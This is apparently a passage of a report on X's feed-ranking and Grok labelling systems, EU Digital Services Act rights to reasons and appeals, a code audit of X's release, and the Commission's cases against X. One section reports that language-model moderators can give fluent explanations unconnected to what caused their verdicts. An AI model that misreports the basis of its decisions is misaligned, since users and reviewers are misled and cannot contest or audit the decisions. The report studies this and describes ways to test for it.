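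The 5 per cent limit favours people who post a lot. Someone with 200 posts in the period can identify the labelled ones if there are nine, but sees only a total if there are ten. Someone with 20 posts or fewer can never identify one, because a single post is at least 5 per cent. X may want to stop spammers from testing which of their posts get through, but the limit also hides the details from honest users whom a faulty classifier flags repeatedly.

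Authors can't easily find out whether X has limited a post by asking their followers, who may see it as usual while X drops it from strangers' feeds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X applies 26 more checks to a post when the viewer doesn't follow its author. X tunes some of the classifiers behind these checks for high recall, so they wrongly flag more posts.

### Reasons and appeals under EU law

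Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to send the author a statement of reasons when it restricts content that it considers illegal or contrary to its terms. The duty covers removal, demotion, loss of payments and account suspension. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the law, names both demotion in ranking and shadowbanning, as Onyx Digital Intelligence points out. The statement must give:

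- the type of restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated tools to find the content or to decide
- the law or the term that the content breaks, and why the platform thinks so
- the ways to challenge the decision

Platforms also send copies, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database, so researchers can count how many decisions a company describes as automated.

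X owes no statement of reasons when it ranks a post low because Phoenix expects few people to reply, since it has not accused the author of breaking a rule. If X demotes a post because Grok recognised prohibited spam, Article 17 normally applies. Labels for slop and engagement bait fall between these cases. X could describe them as ranking signals, but judging a post against a written standard and then taking away most of its score looks a lot like enforcement.

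Article 17 also exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from its explanation requirement. This makes sense for an investment scam that a network posts ten thousand times, but the exemption depends on a classification that may be wrong. If a model mistakes a real customer's reply for coordinated spam, the platform may believe it owes the customer no explanation.

"Under the Hood" can't replace a statement of reasons. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to send that statement by the date the restriction starts, regardless of the account's age or number of posts. A label's name also shows the verdict but not the facts behind it.

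Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. Without this rule, a platform could send the complaint back to the same model, which would probably repeat its first decision.

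If a platform acted on all 995,000 wrong flags a day in the earlier example and one author in twenty complained, reviewing the complaints at three minutes each would take about 310 eight-hour shifts a day. The law sets no minimum time for a review, so a platform could comply on paper by having staff glance at the model's reasons and approve its decision.

A user who still disagrees with a decision can take it to a dispute body outside the company under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. National regulators certify these bodies, which charge users little or nothing. The platform must take part in good faith and pay the fees if the user wins, but it does not have to accept the result. Users may also go to court, which is slower and usually costs more.

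### Error rates, feed settings and risk reports

Other parts of the DSA cover whole systems. Article 15 requires a yearly report that includes indicators of automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms (more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) report twice a year and must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The breakdown excludes Amharic and Burmese, where errors are likely to be more common.

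The Act does not define accuracy, so the reported accuracy depends on what a platform counts. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 200 of the affected users complain and it restores 150 posts, it could report an error rate of 1.5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. The gap would be wider for demotions, because people rarely complain about restrictions they haven't noticed.

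Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed can meet this requirement. It does not rank posts by predicted engagement, but the platform still moderates them.

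Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply only to very large platforms and search engines. At least once a year, these companies must assess how their services could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. They must also do this before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must consider the design of their recommender and moderation systems, and then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

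Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance, and an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the platform tests it. Researchers can get non-public data too, but only to study systemic risks in the EU, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based (Ireland, for X) must approve them first. If a request would endanger a platform's security or trade secrets, the platform can ask for changes, but it must propose another way to supply the information.

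Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that none of the DSA's duties to users or the public requires a platform to publish prompts, model weights or source code. It concludes that X lawfully withheld its prompts because no provision required their publication, not because the DSA allows secrecy to prevent gaming of the system. Researchers might still get such material under Article 40, which Bekavac and Mayer point out neither mentions nor excludes source code.

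### Weaker rights in the United States and Britain

No general federal law in the United States gives users a right to an explanation or an appeal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post and for good-faith decisions to remove material. Texas passed a law in 2021 that would make large platforms explain removals and hear appeals, but the Supreme Court sent a challenge to it back to the lower courts in 2024. American users therefore depend mainly on company policy, and outsiders who want internal records usually need a lawsuit or a government investigation.

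Code audits might matter in American courts. Bekavac and Mayer argue that both Section 230 and the DSA's liability rules protect platforms from responsibility for users' content, but not for their own design choices. If an audit showed that X's boost for paying accounts caused a harm, for example, that evidence would concern X's conduct as well as the post. The argument is plausible but untested in the Supreme Court, which declined in 2023 to decide whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations.

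Britain's Online Safety Act gives most of the power to a regulator, Ofcom, which can demand information from platforms and audit them. Platforms must also have a complaints procedure for users who think that automated tools have removed or demoted a post in a way the terms of service don't allow. Users have no general right to a statement of reasons, so they have to notice a demotion before they can complain about it. Onyx Digital Intelligence's comparison of countries also lists no right for British users to learn why a platform limited a post, but it leaves out the right to complain.

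A user in Spain can demand reasons when X's software limits their replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence finds that a user in South Africa has no comparable right when the same software limits their replies in the same way, because the country's data protection law covers automated decisions only if their effects are legal or substantial.

### Tracing the feed backwards

Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, tested how much outsiders can learn from code. Such audits are very rare. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one in which researchers had read source code, and it concerned news apps. X's repository had about 615,000 lines, far too many to read from beginning to end, so they worked backwards from what a user sees:

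1. Use X's public statements to list the parts worth examining, such as the Grok labels.
2. Start at the code that assembles the finished timeline and follow its connections to those parts.
3. Check that the live product could reach each part, and set aside any code that nothing calls.
4. Trace every signal back to its origin, or to the point where the published code runs out.
5. Classify each part by how much an outsider can inspect, and record each missing piece as a dead end.

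The classification has four levels.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The multiplier for posts by strangers, 0.75 by default |
| III. Interface only | The request and the kind of answer that comes back | Grok's labels for a post |
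| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

The researchers traced how X would rank a hypothetical reply by a paying user for a viewer who doesn't follow that user. They could read the age limit in full and see that the code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 for coming from a stranger and by 0.75 again for being a reply, which leaves 56 per cent of the original score. But X could change both numbers in production, and the original score came from a ranking model that was not released. That model received the user's paid status as an input, so payment could affect the reply's position by an amount that nobody outside X can calculate.

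A review of the public code found 13 places where an outsider could not trace the system any further. In six, only the interface was visible, and in four, only a name. The other three had visible logic but hidden settings, including the real values of all 30 ranking weights, which were set to zero in the public code. The missing pieces included the ranking models, the prompts for Grok's labels and the definitions of those labels. For instance, the code shows that a "spam" label can get a post removed, but not how a post gets that label or how often the label is wrong.

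A label's name is weak evidence of what it means. Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Meta's AI agent Muse that a third party posted in September 2026. The software labels blocked web addresses "safety blocklist" when it reports them to the agent, and the list includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for measurement and it does not affect recommendations. The researchers found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The software can also log how many posts of each kind a particular user receives. This logging is off by default, but outsiders can't see whether X turns it on or what it does with the results. The DSA bans advertising based on profiles that use political opinions, so a regulator would have good reason to ask X about this.

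The check for unused code prevented a different kind of mistake. The repository still contained 36 references to settings that no longer existed, including filters against "competitor" accounts and websites. A keyword search could have led someone to claim that X was suppressing its rivals, although the 2025 feed never ran that code. Many popular guides to X's algorithm rely on isolated pieces of code, so their findings call for the same caution.

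The audit covers the September 2025 release in X's older public repository, not the rewritten repository that X opened in January 2026. The audit's list of dead ends therefore doesn't describe the current release, though its method would work there. Bekavac and Mayer also could not observe the live system, so they could identify the mechanisms in the published code but not how often any of them runs.

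### What X added in 2026 and what it kept back

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a similar criticism of X's January 2026 release. Dataconomy reported that he called it "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency without allowing real auditing. X had left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. X published the weights seven months later, which suggests that the danger was smaller than it had implied.

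The August release answered some of the audit's questions, as the table shows.

| Question | September 2025 release | 2026 releases |
|---|---|---|
| How much does each predicted action count? | Weights set to zero in the code | Weights published, with later changes |
| How does the model predict those actions? | No model | Training code and a small demonstration model, but not the larger one in production |
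| How does a post earn a label? | Names of Grok's labels | Many of the surrounding steps, but not the prompts |
| How severe must a violation be? | Definitions missing | Rules published, with several cut-offs replaced by 9.99 |

Among the parts X has withheld, *What's missing* also lists the store of who follows whom and the code that builds a user's history.

In 2023 Musk said that opening the code would let any interested person determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The 2026 code does not make this possible. Outsiders can calculate a score from the predicted probabilities, but only X's production model can supply those for a real viewer. Even knowing a multiplier may not reveal much about its effect on reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained in 2023 that Twitter's boost for paying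 users could increase a post's reach by a factor of less than two or more than four, depending on the user and the post.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, argued in January 2026 that political bias no longer has to appear in readable code, because a model can learn it from users' reactions. Published weights don't settle whether a model has such a bias, so researchers would have to run the production model on matched posts or compare the posts shown to many real or artificial accounts. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published.

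Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that the company would consider code changes from the public, according to Slashdot. Volunteers could propose a better rule for checking whether an author has already answered a reply, but they can't correct any bad wording in the definition of slop because they aren't allowed to read it.

### Why a written reason may not explain the decision

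Older classifiers return a number with no explanation. A language model can add a fluent explanation to every decision, but that explanation may not describe what caused the decision. Liu and colleagues saw this at Meta, where a model learned to give plausible reasons that had no basis in the policy. Small models such as CoPE return only a 0 or a 1, so any explanation has to come from a separate request. A second model can generate reasons why a post breaks the rule, but it has no record of why the first one flagged it.

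Some causes of a verdict would be very unlikely to appear in the written reason for it. In Hu's experiment, some verdicts depended on which letter stood for "flag", but a user who received such a verdict would probably still be given a paragraph about the post's hostile tone.

A platform can test a model's stated reason for a decision by editing the post and running the model again. Suppose a model flags "I'm going to destroy you on Saturday" and explains that the writer threatens violence. If it still flags the post after testers replace "destroy" with "visit", the supposed threat did not decide the case. Testers could also rewrite the original in another dialect, keeping its meaning. If the verdict changes, dialect affected the decision, even though the explanation never mentions it. Users can't run these tests because they don't have the model or the prompt.

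A statement of reasons can help an individual even if it doesn't give the true cause of the decision, because the platform has to defend the claim it made. If the platform says a post contains a threat, the author can reply that the sentence refers to a chess match, and a human reviewer can check. These statements are much less useful for finding discrimination, because every decision in a biased set can come with a sensible justification. Finding the pattern requires comparing many decisions across groups.

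The rule a model applies can also change without notice to users. The DSA requires platforms to describe their moderation policies in their terms, including the use of algorithms, and to tell users about significant changes to those terms. Suppose a platform bans harassment, but its prompt tells the model to allow insults aimed at politicians. If an engineer deletes that instruction, the model starts removing posts it used to allow, even though the public rule hasn't changed. Switching models can have the same effect with an identical prompt, because the new model may be stricter.

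Bekavac and Mayer warn that an auditor who runs a language model again on the same post may get a different label, even with access to the prompt and model. X labels each post once and stores the result, so auditors also need the stored labels. Better record-keeping would solve part of the problem. A platform could set the model to choose its most probable answer, archive each version, and record the model and prompt versions with each decision. An auditor could then repeat most decisions and see which ones changed after an update. Article 17 does not require version numbers, although they would reveal little to a spammer.

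### The Commission's cases against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. Bekavac and Mayer list three breaches: the deceptive design of the paid checkmark, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and poor data access for researchers. Researchers need that access to study ranking from outside, though the decision did not concern ranking.

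In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply on transparency and researchers' access to data, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, which puts the deadline in mid-January 2027. X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision against it. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine.

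On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a separate investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. This followed an outcry over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users made with the chatbot. On the same day the Commission widened a December 2023 case about X's recommender systems to include the switch to what it called a "Grok-based recommender system", in a statement quoted by CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). X's ranker uses Grok's architecture but predicts engagement, so the Commission will have to examine it separately from the chatbot and from the service that labels posts.

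In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) called on the Commission to enforce the law firmly; the Grok investigation was still open at the time, on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission disagreed, platforms could leave some of their most powerful models out of the reports meant to reveal their risks.

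The European Commission has shown that it will challenge the design of a feed. In November 2026, it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok can still respond before any final decision. The case about X's recommender has moved more slowly. Since it opened in 2023, X has replaced the ranking model, rewritten the public code and changed the weights several times, so a decision about the 2023 feed would reveal little about the current one.
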